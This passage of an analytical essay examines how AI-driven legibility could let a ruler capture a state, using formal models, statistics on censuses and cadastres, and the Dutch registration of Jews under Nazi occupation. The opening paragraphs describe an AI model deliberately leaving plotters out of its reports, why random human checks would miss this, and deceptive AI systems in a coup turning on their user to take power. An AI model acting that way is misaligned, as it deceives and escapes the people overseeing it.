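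A ruler could have people check some of the model's work, but random checks are unlikely to find a few deliberate omissions. Suppose the model reads the messages of a million people and leaves ten plotters out of its report. If the ruler's staff reread the messages of a thousand people chosen at random, they have about a 1 percent chance of reading any of the plotters' messages. Having a second model read all the messages would work better, provided the two models don't share faults or hidden aims. Kulveit and colleagues expect that meaningful review of AI decisions may depend on more AI.

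This difficulty is greatest for someone who uses AI to get rid of human helpers. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, the version of Forethought's report on the forum LessWrong, argues that such a person has to trust the AI to seize power and can't easily use people to control it, so misaligned systems could very easily take power for themselves. Forethought likewise thinks that a coup with deceptive AI might succeed for a while, until the systems turned on the person they had helped. The population would then still be legible, but to the AI systems instead of that person.

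### Slow adoption, rival holders and useful records

One reply is that institutions adopt technology slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing applications, and adopting those applications. They argue that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind technical ability because organizations and regulators limit its speed.

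In November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, who expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade. The two groups still disagree about the long run, but they agree that AI will work mostly as a tool until someone develops a strong form of general intelligence. They also agree that, through at least 2029, AI will remain unsuitable for settings that demand very high reliability.

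The long-run disagreement is hard to settle with evidence. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the two positions as worldviews, each of which can seem almost true by definition to the people who hold it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a rebuttal, accepts that adoption is slow where safety is critical, but objects that gradual early effects don't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticize writers who treat advanced AI as a universal solvent that will dissolve human institutions.

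Slow adoption is a good reason to expect armies and courts to depend on people for years, which weakens the fifth premise in the near term. It is a weaker reason to expect states to be slow in using AI to monitor people. Hospitals and airlines demand reliability because mistakes have serious consequences for them, but a secret police that arrests a hundred people to catch ten conspirators may not care about the other ninety. Surveillance equipment can also spread quickly. Alston and Carugati report that Flock Safety, an American company founded in 2017, has installed about 90,000 automatic number-plate readers in roughly 6,000 municipalities. No comprehensive federal law governs their use.

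Another reply is that no single holder has all the data. American police used to ask Google for a list of the phones that had been near a crime scene, and these requests rose from a handful in 2016 to more than 11,000 in 2020. Google then changed how it stored location data, which made the technique largely obsolete before the Supreme Court heard a case about it in April 2026. This shows that a private company can reduce what the state sees faster than a court can. But the protection depended on Google, which had previously supplied the data and could change its storage again. A government might also buy similar data elsewhere or compel a company to cooperate, so rival holders protect people only while they are willing and able to refuse.

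The third reply is that citizens often want the state to see more. Alston and Carugati note that many recent expansions of legibility in the United States answered public demand, including emergency alerts about abducted children and simpler tax filing for honest taxpayers. Number-plate readers help police find missing people as well as stolen cars. Welfare officials need to know who is entitled to a payment, and vaccination staff need to know which children they have missed. These uses don't refute any of the five premises, but they mean that keeping society opaque to prevent capture would sacrifice services that citizens want. They also make the danger harder to notice. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state run largely by AI could have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services even as its citizens lost the ability to influence it.

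## Formal models of visibility, taxation and repression

The argument that AI makes a whole society capturable relies on the assumption that a ruler who sees more can do more. Economists and political scientists have built models that let us check this assumption by specifying what each person knows and wants and working out what each would do. The models below start with a ruler already in office and don't describe how anyone seizes power, so they can be used to study how much the centre is worth to whoever holds it and how easily he can keep it.

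### Taxing a harvest

*Geography, Transparency, and Institutions* (Mayshar, Moav and Neeman 2017) models a ruler who owns the land and a farmer who works it. The harvest is large only if the farmer works hard and the weather is good. The ruler can see the harvest but not the work, so after a poor harvest he can't tell a lazy farmer from an unlucky one. He gets a signal about the weather, but it may be wrong.

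The ruler can make the farmer work by paying him a bonus after a large harvest. He can also threaten to evict the farmer if the harvest is poor even though a signal indicates good weather. Eviction is expensive because the ruler has to find and train a replacement. If the signal is unreliable, he would evict too many hard-working farmers by mistake, so he relies on the bonus alone. The farmer then stays on his land year after year and in effect owns it. If the signal is accurate enough, the ruler adds the threat and cuts the bonus.

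Let p be the probability of good weather and q the probability that the signal is right, where q = 0.5 means the signal is no better than a coin toss and q = 1 means it is always right. A hard-working farmer loses his land when the weather is bad and the signal is wrong, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). If an eviction costs the ruler x, mistaken evictions cost him an expected (1 − p)(1 − q)x per farmer each year, and this loss shrinks as q rises.

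Mayshar and colleagues illustrate the model with good weather in four years out of five, an average harvest of 1 and an eviction cost of two average harvests. The ruler collects 0.30 of an average harvest when q, the accuracy of his signal, is below about 0.84. Above that point he threatens the farmer with eviction, and his revenue rises with q, reaching about 0.37 when the signal is perfect. The farmer's income drops from 0.70 to about 0.64 as soon as the ruler starts using the threat, but at first the cost of mistaken evictions offsets the ruler's entire gain. Improving the signal from a coin toss to 80 percent accuracy therefore doesn't raise the ruler's revenue, but a small further improvement exposes the farmer to eviction.

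The threshold also depends on the eviction cost, x. Halving x in the same example lowers the threshold from 0.84 to about 0.71, so a ruler who can replace people more easily can threaten them on the basis of less accurate information. AI could give the ruler more accurate information and also lower x by making it easier to do without a particular person.

A second version of the model adds a governor, who collects a district's revenue and can report a good year as bad. As in Garfias and Sellars's theory, the king starts replacing his intermediaries once his own information, here a signal about the district, is good enough. Until then, the governor stays in office, hands over the bad-year amount every year and keeps the surplus from good years. The threat of dismissal works only because the king's signal doesn't come from the governor. An AI system that reads the governor's paperwork perfectly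 gives the king nothing to compare it with, unless the paperwork contradicts itself.

### Egypt and Mesopotamia

In ancient Egypt, the Nile flood gave the king a signal of how much farmers could produce. The flood varied greatly and unpredictably from year to year, but in any one year farmers along the valley faced similar conditions. Officials recorded its height, so the king could estimate well what each district should yield. Mayshar and colleagues think this explains why early pharaohs could appoint and remove their governors and why provincial towns had little independent power. It would also explain why peasants didn't own their fields and why the few private leases that survive ran for only a year. Scott uses similar reasoning to argue that grain is easier to tax than root crops.

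In southern Mesopotamia, peasants were tenants who depended on canals, and the local elite who rationed the water knew the state of the fields. A distant king relied on that knowledge, so a city that conquered another still needed the defeated elite to keep revenue coming in. Sargon of Akkad, who united the region in about 2350 BCE, placed royal officials alongside the traditional rulers, and his state lasted less than two centuries. In northern Mesopotamia, farmers relied on uneven rainfall, which made the state of the fields hard for even a local lord to judge. Many families there owned the land they worked, and a typical centre controlled only the land within about five kilometres.

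The comparison suggests that a usurper in Egypt could have used the same flood records and dismissed the same governors as the king he replaced, while a conqueror in southern Mesopotamia had to bargain with each city. But several explanations can fit three cases. Deserts made it hard for Egyptian peasants to flee, and boats made it cheap to carry grain taxes to the capital. The evidence that officials set taxes by the height of the flood comes from the Middle Ages, and Mayshar and colleagues only conjecture that the pharaohs did the same. They also count the Mesopotamian elite's control of the water as a form of transparency, although it let the elite punish farmers by cutting off their water as well as learn about them.

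Mayshar and colleagues also cite research by Raul Sanchez de la Sierra that bears more directly on capture. In the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, a rise in the price of coltan, a bulky ore that miners can't easily hide, led rival armed groups to stop fighting and a single group to monopolize violence in the coltan areas. A rise in the price of gold, which is easy to hide, did not have this effect, which suggests that visible wealth made a place worth holding permanently.

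### Repression before anyone protests

Phones make it easier both to organize a protest and to find its organizers. Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, model a government and an opposition that both benefit from such technology. The government chooses how much effort to put into preventive repression, meaning surveillance, censorship and other measures to stop opponents from organizing, while the opposition chooses how much to put into organizing. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own, and the government falls only if prevention fails and the opposition then succeeds.

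In the model, the government represses more if it expects the opposition to work harder. The opposition works less if it expects more repression, because its effort is wasted if the police break up the group first. Better technology therefore always increases preventive repression. Even technology that helps only the opposition has this effect, because the government responds to the extra effort it expects.

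Dragu and Lupu illustrate this with a simple version of the model. Prevention works with probability r, and an opposition that has organized succeeds with probability d, so the government falls with probability (1 − r)d. Achieving r costs the government r²/2t and achieving d costs the opposition d²/2t, where t is the level of technology. The government's best reply is r = td and the opposition's is d = t(1 − r), which together give r = t²/(1 + t²) and d = t/(1 + t²).

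| Technology (t) | Prevention works (r) | Organized opposition succeeds (d) | Government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.58 | 25% | 43% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |

In Dragu and Lupu's model, improving technology first endangers the government and later protects it. The turning point depends on the cost functions they chose, and the technology level t has no unit, so we can't tell which side of the turning point a country is on. The finding that preventive repression rises with technology needs weaker assumptions, but it still doesn't account for people who join the opposition because the police arrested a relative. The model also makes the government's success depend only on its effort, which assumes that it always knows whom to watch.

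The assumption that technology helps both sides may not hold for AI. If AI makes surveillance much cheaper but does little to help people organize, the version of the model in which only the government benefits is a better guide. In that version, the government's risk of falling declines steadily as t rises. Dragu and Lupu gave tapping every landline call as an example of surveillance too expensive to carry out, but automatic transcription has weakened that limit.

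Successful prevention is hard to observe. Dragu and Lupu point out that a fall in the number of protesters shot could mean that fewer protests start. Researchers who study only movements that organized would then underestimate how secure the government is.

### Ratings that combine politics with good conduct

Some forms of control don't require the police. Tirole (2021), in *Digital dystopia*, considers an authority that manages what people learn about each other's behaviour. The authority may be an autocratic government, a democratic majority, a private platform or a religious organization. If it combines information about a person's political attitudes with information about how well they treat others, people start to care about behaviour they would otherwise ignore.

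An invented example shows how this could work. A landlord wants tenants who pay their rent and has no interest in politics. One adult in ten is a bad payer, and one in twenty has joined a protest. The state gives a low score to everyone in either group. About 69 percent of people with low scores are then bad payers, so the landlord turns away everyone with a low score, including protesters who always pay on time. If half the population had protested, only about 18 percent of people with low scores would be bad payers, and the landlord would have much less reason to use the score.

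This fits Tirole's conclusion that such ratings work best in a politically docile society. He adds that they work best where social ties are weak. In the example, a landlord who had known the applicant for years wouldn't need the score. The authority can also lower people's scores because of the company they keep. Tirole finds that this strengthens the authority's control but destroys the social fabric. In a January 2020 draft, he stresses that rulers can control society this way without brutal repression or misinformation.

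The landlord example holds only if the score's components are hard to separate. If the landlord could buy a reliable record of rent payments alone, the protest would no longer matter to him. AI could help a government infer political attitudes from ordinary posts and add them to a rating, but it could also help landlords work out which part of a low score is about money.

### Whether fear costs a ruler information

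Ratings, polls and cheering crowds may not show what people really think. Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a preference one doesn't hold because one fears the consequences of honesty. A small fine is enough to make someone who mildly dislikes lying applaud a ruler they oppose, but someone who hates lying will do so only to avoid prison. As punishments get harsher, more of the ruler's opponents applaud him, so the applause reveals less about his actual support. In late 1989, Romania's Communist leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, addressed a crowd in Bucharest that party officials had assembled to support him. He was visibly shocked when the crowd jeered, and he was executed four days later.

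Ronald Wintrobe concluded in 1998 that rulers face a "dictator's dilemma", in which repression makes a ruler less secure because he no longer knows what his subjects think. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, accept that repression leaves a ruler less informed but show that it need not make him less secure. A repressive ruler also has security forces ready to use, so it is easier for him to act without knowing whether he needs to.

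Their model has a ruler and an opposition, neither of whom knows whether the ruler is popular. Both see a public signal, such as a rally. The signal always indicates support if he is popular. If he is unpopular, it indicates support with probability f, which rises with repression because people falsify their preferences. The ruler then decides whether to mobilize his security forces, which costs him less the more repressive the regime is, and the opposition decides whether to challenge him. A challenge succeeds only if he is unpopular and has not mobilized. If p is now the prior probability that he is popular, both sides update it to p/(p + (1 − p)f) after a signal of support.

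Suppose p is 50 percent, and the opposition holds back only if it is at least 80 percent sure that the ruler is popular.

- Under mild repression, f might be 10 percent. After a friendly rally both sides are 91 percent sure that the ruler is popular, so the opposition stays at home and he doesn't need to mobilize.
- Under moderate repression, f might be 50 percent, and a friendly rally makes both sides only 67 percent sure. The opposition will challenge him unless he mobilizes. If mobilizing costs half of what his office is worth to him, he prefers to take the risk, and he loses power one time in three.
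- Under severe repression, f might be 90 percent, and the rally tells them almost nothing. But if mobilizing now costs only a tenth of the value of his office, he does it every time and survives.

In this example, the ruler is in most danger at the middle level of repression. A mildly repressive ruler is safer but not necessarily better off, because people who dislike him usually show it and he then has to mobilize at great expense.

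Gehlbach and colleagues add that the problem comes partly from what the opposition believes, so a ruler can ease it by holding an election that he might lose. In the moderate case above, his best election is one that he always wins if he is popular and wins half the time if he isn't. A victory is then just convincing enough to deter a challenge, and his chance of surviving rises from two in three to five in six. In an earlier paper with the same title, Gehlbach and Luo (2022) argue that the dilemma disappears if the ruler can adjust punishments to produce exactly the amount of self-censorship he wants. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression*, similarly find that a government limits censorship to keep itself informed.

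The basic model assumes that the ruler and the opposition see the same signal, but AI could change this by giving the ruler information from private messages. If only the ruler learns whether he is popular in the moderate case, an unpopular ruler will sometimes leave his forces in barracks as a bluff, because the opposition takes this as a sign of confidence. With this change to the model, he bluffs half the time, the opposition challenges half of the rulers who don't mobilize, and his risk of falling drops from one in three to one in twelve. This result requires AI that can identify people's real views despite preference falsification, and people who know that it reads their messages may falsify those too.

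### Finding 10,000 plotters among 100 million adults

A ruler who knows that he is unpopular still doesn't know who is planning a coup. Suppose that 10,000 of a country's 100 million adults are plotters, and that a machine scans everyone's messages and correctly classifies 99 percent of plotters and 99 percent of everyone else. It flags 9,900 plotters, but it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 99,990,000 adults, or 999,900 people. Only about 1 percent of the more than one million people flagged are plotters.

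The police could run a second test on everyone on the list. If it is equally accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, the share of plotters among those flagged again rises to about 49.5 percent, and a third such test would raise it to 99 percent.

| Tests failed | Plotters still on the list | Others still on the list | Share who are plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,900 | 999,900 | 1.0% |
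| 2 | 9,801 | 9,999 | 49.5% |
| 3 | 9,703 | 100 | 99.0% |

The odds that a person is a plotter start at 1 to 9,999, and each test that flags the person multiplies them by 0.99/0.01, or 99. This is correct only if the tests' mistakes are independent, and asking the same model twice doesn't make them so. If it flags a crime novelist because she writes to her editor about poisons, it will probably flag her again, since the messages and the model are the same. Suppose that one in ten of the people the first test wrongly flagged have a trait that always misleads the second. After two tests, about 109,000 innocent people are still on the list, and plotters make up about 8 percent of it instead of 49.5 percent. A different model may make many of the same mistakes if its developers trained it on similar text. An informer or a bank record is more likely to be wrong about different people.

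The plotters are hard to find because they are rare. If 30 million adults opposed the ruler and he used the same test to list them, the list would be about 98 percent correct. It would contain far too many people to imprison, but he could deny them all government jobs.

The usefulness of a list that is 99 percent wrong depends on how much the ruler loses from mistakes. Let B be what he gains by acting against a plotter and C what he loses by acting against an innocent person. With one plotter to every 101 others, acting against the whole list is worthwhile if B is more than 101 times C. A government that has to answer to courts and voters can't arrest a million people when about 99 percent of them are innocent. A ruler who doesn't care about false accusations has a much smaller C, especially if he only stops people from boarding trains or freezes their bank accounts for a week. C is similar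 to the loss from a mistaken eviction in the model of the farmer.

The list can also deter people from joining the plot, even though most of the people on it are innocent, because joining raises a person's chance of being flagged by the machine from 1 percent to 99 percent. But if the police repeated the test every month, and its mistakes fell on different people each time, they would flag about one innocent adult in nine within a year. Some 11 million people, a thousand times the number of plotters, would then have a reason to dislike the ruler.

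## Statistics on state information across countries and centuries

The accuracy of a ruler's information is an assumption in a formal model, but researchers who compare real states have to measure it. No government publishes figures on the information it lacks, so researchers mostly look at how accurate a state's census is, which record-keeping institutions it has, or how long it has kept a land register.

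### Counting people who round their ages

The ages recorded in a census can show some of its mistakes. Most populations have nearly as many people aged 39 or 41 as aged 40. If a census lists far more 40-year-olds, many people must have given a round number, or the census-taker must have guessed one for them. Demographers call this age heaping.

The Whipple index measures heaping on ages that end in 0 or 5. It covers ages 23 to 62, and eight of those forty ages end in 0 or 5, so about a fifth of people should report such an age. Suppose a census counts 1,000,000 people in this range, and 320,000 of them report an age ending in 0 or 5. The expected number is 200,000, so the index is 320,000/200,000 × 100 = 160. An index of 100 means no heaping, and 500 means that every reported age ends in 0 or 5. In this example, at least 120,000 people rounded, which is 15 percent of those whose true age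 ended in another digit.

The Whipple index misses other habits, such as a preference for even numbers. The Myers index checks all ten final digits. A simple count would favour low digits, because there are usually more people aged 30 than 39, so the method repeats the count from ten starting ages and adds up the results. Each digit should then account for 10 percent of the total. The index adds up the gaps between each digit's share and 10 percent and, in its usual version, halves the sum. If 19 percent of ages end in 0, 15 percent in 5 and 8.25 percent in each of the other digits, the gaps add up to 28 points and the index is 14, so at least 14 percent of people must have reported a wrong final digit.

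In *The Art of Counting the Governed*, Lee and Zhang (2013) use age heaping to measure how much contact people have with the state. They argue that people learn their exact ages largely because the state uses age to decide who can vote, enrol in school or serve in the army. The state also issues documents with birth dates and runs schools that teach arithmetic. In Soviet Central Asia, exact ages became important, especially for women, once the authorities required couples to register their marriages and prove their ages. Many men avoided the registry and went to a mullah instead.

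People can have contact with the state without obeying it. Lee and Zhang give the example of Italy, where people hide income and cheat on official forms because they expect the state to come after them otherwise. Age heaping is therefore a poor guide to enforcement, although it is evidence about recording.

Earlier research had found that poor countries have more civil wars. Some scholars took low income as a sign that a state couldn't find and suppress rebels, but poverty might also cause wars by giving people less to lose from fighting. Using data on more than 75 countries between 1950 and 2012, Lee and Zhang (2013) find that civil wars are less likely to begin where age data are more accurate, even after allowing for economic conditions. This is the closest these statistics come to evidence about capture, and it suggests that legibility helps whoever is already in office. It may not apply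 to coups, because coup-makers, unlike most rebels, start inside the state. Lee and Zhang's 2017 article, which uses the Myers index and data on more than 120 countries, is about public services.

The main weakness of age heaping as a measure of state information is that it partly reflects schooling. Lee and Zhang count state schools as a form of contact with the state, but learning your age at school doesn't put you on a police list. Educated people may also be better at organizing against a government, so a link between age heaping and political stability could have little to do with what officials know. The measure also stops working once nearly everyone knows their age. Most rich countries now score close to 100 on the Whipple index, whether or not their police can look up anyone's address. These are also the countries where AI would have the most records to read.

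### Five institutions since 1789

Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues (2020), in *The Lay of the Land*, look at institutions instead of answers to a census. Their index of "information capacity" covers 85 states from 1789 onwards and has five components:

- a reliable census at regular intervals
- regular statistical yearbooks
- a civil register, which records births, marriages and deaths
- a population register, which keeps track of who lives where
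- a permanent government agency that processes statistics

They combine the five using item response theory, a method from educational testing. An examiner who knows which questions are hard can compare pupils who got different ones right. In the same way, a state gets more credit for an institution that only the best-informed states have than for a common one.

Brambor and colleagues deliberately leave outcomes such as vaccination rates out of their measure. If researchers infer a state's capacity from its vaccination rate, they can't then use that capacity to explain the rate. The power to act is kept out of the definition of legibility for the same reason.

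Vom Hau and colleagues point out that the index records whether a census took place but not how good it was, and that its sample leans towards Western Europe and the Americas. The index also mixes yearbooks, which contain only totals, with population registers, which contain names, and this difference matters for the question of capture.

Brambor and colleagues find that information capacity tends to rise when a state extends the right to vote, but not when political competition increases. Governments with broad electorates may therefore have created many of the records a captor would find. The association doesn't show why those governments built their records.

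### Land registers and taxes

D'Arcy and Nistotskaya (2017), in *State First, Then Democracy*, measure legibility by the history of a country's cadastre. Their index counts the years a state has kept a cadastre and gives more weight to the years when it was good. They argue that democracies provide better public services if the state could already enforce its rules before it democratized. Elections can make a politician's promise of roads more credible, but the state still has to make people pay for the roads.

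The index gives each of 78 countries a single score, so it can't show what happened in a country after its cadastre improved. The sample is a greater problem for studying capture, because D'Arcy and Nistotskaya chose countries with fairly durable experience of democracy, which leaves out many of the places where someone seized central power.

D'Arcy, Nistotskaya and Olsson (2024), in *Cadasters and Economic Growth*, extended the data to 159 countries over the past thousand years. States have rarely abandoned a cadastre, but some of the exceptions coincide with a change of rulers. Cambodia had no working cadastre from 1975 to 1979, when the Khmer Rouge controlled the country, so a captor can evidently do without one. Timor-Leste's cadastre lapsed after Indonesia, which had run it, withdrew in 1999.

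vom Hau and colleagues measure the link between information and taxation by using Lee and Zhang's census scores to compare countries in each decade from 1980 to 2010, with 225 observations for total taxes. The table gives the extra revenue, in percentage points of GDP, associated with a legibility score one standard deviation higher, which is roughly the gap between an average country and one that scores higher than five in six countries.

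| Type of revenue | Legibility alone | Allowing for income, democracy and geography |
|---|---|---|
| All taxes | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| Direct taxes | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Indirect taxes | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Personal income tax | 1.7 | 0.3 (could be chance) |

The estimate for all taxes falls by more than half once the comparison allows for other differences between countries, and the remaining 3.1 points may still reflect differences that weren't measured. It is also odd that personal income tax has no clear link with legibility, since collecting it should depend heavily on knowing who earns what. vom Hau and colleagues suggest that this is because the tax is small in much of the developing world. Another possibility is that tax offices get their information from employers, in which case the accuracy of the census hardly matters.

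### Whether records come before revenue

Good records might be a result of high revenue rather than a cause of it, since a rich state can afford better clerks. Vom Hau and colleagues reply that the first statistical offices cost very little. Argentina's, founded in 1864, had a director, three officials and a concierge, and accounted for 0.4 percent of the Interior Ministry's spending. Chile's early censuses relied on parish records that the Catholic Church had already collected.

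In Chile, better records came before some new taxes. A cadastre in the 1830s registered only about 12,000 properties, but the state later assessed more than 43,000. Revenue from internal taxes rose almost fortyfold between 1840 and 1875. A new cadastral map of 1874 included urban property for the first time, and a tax on that property followed in 1878. But Chile also had commodity booms and won two wars in this period, either of which could have strengthened the state. When the state began to earn large revenues from nitrate, it abolished the new direct taxes. It still had records of who owned what but no longer needed the owners' money, much like the rentier states that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

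Landowners in both countries helped collect the data. Chile's association of large landowners first feared that the government would use the figures to raise taxes, but came to value them for predicting commodity prices. In Argentina, one of the two main industrial lobbies refused a request for help in 1885, and the census of 1895 counted factories well but measured their output poorly. A state that depends on powerful people for its information may therefore know less about them than about everyone else. Degrave (2024) notes in *The Limits of Informational Capacity* that elites in twentieth-century Colombia and Brazil subverted land registers to keep their taxes down.

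vom Hau and colleagues think that causation runs essentially one way, from information to revenue. The evidence from colonial Mexico suggests a loop. Garfias and Sellars find that after the new refining process made silver output visible and the Crown displaced its intermediaries, it invested more in collecting information in the mining districts than elsewhere. The gap between these districts and others persisted. Central control was therefore partly a cause of good records, as Scott's history of cadastres also suggests.

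The Mexican case is more convincing than most cross-country comparisons because the initial change came from a discovery in chemistry, not from an already strong government. But the same process made more ore worth refining, so the Crown may have wanted tighter control over the mines partly because they had become more valuable. Degrave adds that a lucky discovery doesn't show what happens when a state sets out to make its society legible.

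### The French cadastre

Napoleon's cadastre was a deliberate attempt of that kind. Officials surveyed different places at different times, so the places can be compared. Before the survey, the land tax was very uneven. An official report of 1817 put the average rate at 16.6 percent in Cantal and 10 percent in neighbouring Haute-Loire. Within a single département, some people paid 2.4 percent and others 50 percent. From 1807, officials chose one or two cantons in each département every year, mapped every plot and had state-appointed experts value it. They had covered a third of the country when Napoleon fell in 1814.

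The restored Bourbon monarchy inherited the cadastral survey but had little wish to complete it as planned. Royalists disliked its centralization and thought the maps would confirm the Revolution's confiscations of land. A law of 1821 made the cadastre optional, let local landowners value the land, and ended the aim of equalizing taxes between communes. Surveyors finished the last communes in about 1846.

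Degrave dated the surveys in 2,697 cantons. As the state surveyed more of a département, the land tax it collected there didn't rise, and may have fallen. Tax collectors became no more professional, and the state spent as much as before on lodging soldiers with people who paid late. Villagers didn't attack gendarmes noticeably less often. The maps did have practical uses. Five years after a central survey, a canton was 3.6 percent more likely to have a public works project, and surveys also seem to have encouraged communes to lease or sell their common land.

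The effect on revenue appeared later and depended on who had carried out the survey. In 1881, communes in cantons that the central government had surveyed before 1821 paid about 3.5 percent more direct tax per person than nearby communes surveyed under the later system. The communes surveyed earlier also tended to be more populous and closer to administrative capitals. Degrave adjusts for these differences, but others could remain. The published version, *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026), concludes that when politics is unstable, better records may strengthen the state only locally.

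This is good evidence that records don't produce revenue by themselves, but weaker evidence about a ruler determined to extract more. Officials presented the cadastre as a way to share the land tax fairly, not to increase it. Governments also increasingly relied on indirect taxes, which rose from 20 percent of ordinary revenue to around 60 percent from the 1820s. Until 1848 only men who paid enough direct tax could vote, so a higher land tax would also have enlarged the electorate.

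The French case also provides evidence on how state information passes from one regime to the next, which few statistical studies do. A new regime inherited the maps and the unfinished survey and chose to weaken the programme, partly because landowners objected. Yet the work done under Napoleon may still have been raising revenue several regimes later, under the Third Republic.

### Who gets onto the register

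A national score also doesn't show which people the records cover. In 1966 Tanzania made birth registration compulsory in its major towns, which had about 5 percent of the country's population but a far larger share of its taxable wealth. Many people thought that registering with the state would lead to taxation, so in the 1960s the vice-president had to promise publicly that registering to vote would not.

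The reform allows a comparison of people born up to ten years before and after it, in the towns and the surrounding districts. It raised the share of people with a birth certificate by about 6 percentage points, in a sample where only 13 percent had one. Those who registered because of the reform were more likely to attend secondary school or university, have a pension and pay tax to the central government. Registration did not affect whether they attended primary school, where officials had less control over who got in. The tax estimate is imprecise because it comes from a survey of about 30,000 people, while the schooling results use census records for more than 4 million.

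The reform had less effect where taxes were higher. The people it persuaded to register were three times as likely as the full sample to have university-educated parents. This suggests that where the state can't force everyone to register, its register may cover the elite first. That would help a captor find senior officials and property owners, who could organize resistance in the capital, but it would be much less useful against a rural rebellion.

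### Why a study of coups would be difficult

Apart from civil war, these studies mostly measure taxes, public services and centralization. Outside research on wartime occupations, hardly anyone has tested statistically whether good records help a captor. A state that collects an extra 3 percent of GDP in tax is worth more to whoever controls it, so the findings on taxes still bear on what a captor would gain. But a richer state can also pay its soldiers better, which may make it harder to overthrow.

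A direct test could start with a list of coup attempts since 1950. It would compare how often attempts succeeded in countries with better and worse records, and then how long the new rulers stayed in power. The second comparison is probably more important, because records probably help more with holding power than with seizing it. Researchers would have to measure legibility before each attempt, because new rulers may improve the records or destroy them.

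Strong, rich states count their people well and rarely have coups, so a simple comparison would make legibility look like protection against capture even if it did nothing to prevent it. Experiments on tax collection avoid this problem by choosing at random whom the state makes visible, but nobody can assign coups at random. Researchers could limit the comparison to countries with similar incomes and armies, but this would leave few cases. Lee and Zhang's measure provides only 345 scores, scattered between 1960 and 2015, so many coups would have no recent score.

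## Cases in which occupiers and coup-makers took over records

There are too few coups for a good statistical study, so most of the evidence on captured records comes from the history of particular occupations. People who warn about the danger of good records usually cite the Netherlands under German rule. *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes 2006) reports that 27 percent of the 140,000 people whom the Nazis classed as full Jews survived there, compared with 60 percent in Belgium and 75 percent in France. The Netherlands also had more complete population records than either country, but historians disagree about how much of the difference was due to the records.

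### How the Dutch registration worked

Dutch municipalities had kept population registers under common rules since 1850. From 1938 each resident had an individual card that stated their religion, and clerks updated it when the person moved or married. *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van Joden* (Tammes, 2009) describes how the occupiers first planned to compile a list of Jews from these cards. Jacob Lentz, the Dutch official who ran the State Inspectorate of Population Registers, advised against it. The cards showed who belonged to a Jewish congregation, but the German rules defined a Jew mainly by the number of Jewish grandparents, and tracing everyone's ancestry through older registers would take years.

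The occupiers therefore had to ask people for the information. In January 1941 they ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register with their municipality. Almost everyone obeyed. The Anne Frank House's *All Jews need to register* gives a total of 160,820 registrations, including 140,552 people counted as full Jews. The deportations were still eighteen months away, and many people assumed the authorities could find the information anyway, in government files or the congregation's own register. So the old records helped the occupiers even though they didn't list anyone's grandparents, because they made hiding the information seem pointless.

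Clerks compared each form with the person's card, marked the card with a "J" and attached a clip to make it stand out in the drawer. The forms went to Lentz's office, which sent comments to 324 of the 526 municipalities that had submitted forms. The most common fault was that the mayor had forgotten to initial a date. Lentz processed the results with a rented Hollerith machine, which sorted and counted punched cards. Tammes read the surviving letters between Lentz and the mayors and found no municipality that had sabotaged or disrupted the registration.

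The German security police also needed current addresses. Lentz's office took months to produce a card catalogue, even with 25 typists from the Jewish Council, the body through which the Germans gave orders to the Jewish population. The police lost patience and demanded lists directly from the municipalities, then demanded new ones in 1942. Most provinces had to deliver the new lists by 15 July, the day the first deportation train left the transit camp at Westerbork. Most Jews either received a summons at their recorded address or were at home when the police came for them.

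The records also let officials check what people had said about themselves. In 1941, 18,886 people classed as full Jews said they were married to a non-Jew. Lentz's office thought the number was too high, and when the occupiers decided to exempt many Jews in such marriages from deportation, they made them register again. Only about 9,500 had registered by the end of November 1942. Tammes thinks that without the earlier count, thousands more people might have qualified for the exemption.

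*De administratieve verhulling van het lot van vervolgden tijdens de Endlösung* (2022), a study of the agencies that handled these data, reports that because the regime kept the fate of the deportees secret, officials later had to conceal or destroy personal data they had recorded on its orders.

One surviving list of Amsterdam's Jews contains 77,238 names. Tammes (2017), in *Surviving the Holocaust*, linked it to several lists of the dead. He matched people by the first two letters of their first name and of their surname, plus their date of birth. Only 76 of these combinations occurred twice, so record linkage needs very little information when birth dates are accurate. He concludes that between 74.3 and 75.3 percent of the people on the list died as a result of Nazi persecution, depending on how he counts natural deaths.

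The people on this list were equally visible to the occupiers, but their chances of survival differed greatly. Tammes estimates a survival chance of 24 percent for a Dutch-born woman aged 15 to 30 who had no job, belonged to the main Jewish congregation and was married to a Jew. If her husband wasn't Jewish, the estimate is 63 percent. Unskilled workers were much more likely to die than senior managers. These differences arose partly because the occupiers exempted some people, using the records to administer the exemptions. Another likely reason is that people with money or non-Jewish relatives found it easier to hide.

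### A test across 21 territories

Many historians have considered registration essential. David Luebke and Sybil Milton thought it necessary for raids, internment and deportation. Louis de Jong, who wrote the standard Dutch history of the war, called it one of the most fatal measures taken against Jews in the Netherlands. According to Croes, J.C.H. Blom's comparison of western European countries gave most weight to the efficiency of the Dutch bureaucracy, especially its nearly complete registration of the population and its hard-to-forge identity cards.

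Tammes turned such views into two hypotheses. If registration was necessary, the death rate should have been low wherever the occupiers didn't register Jews. If registration was only a useful aid, the death rate should have been higher where registration took place than where it was absent or incomplete. He sorted 21 occupied or allied territories into three groups and compared their death rates, most of which came from the sociologist Helen Fein. The last column of the table gives the death rates predicted by the straight line he fitted to the data.

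| Registration of Jews | Lowest death rate | Highest death rate | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deportation and killing | 18% (Bulgaria) | 92% (Kavala, in Bulgarian-occupied Greece) | 59% |
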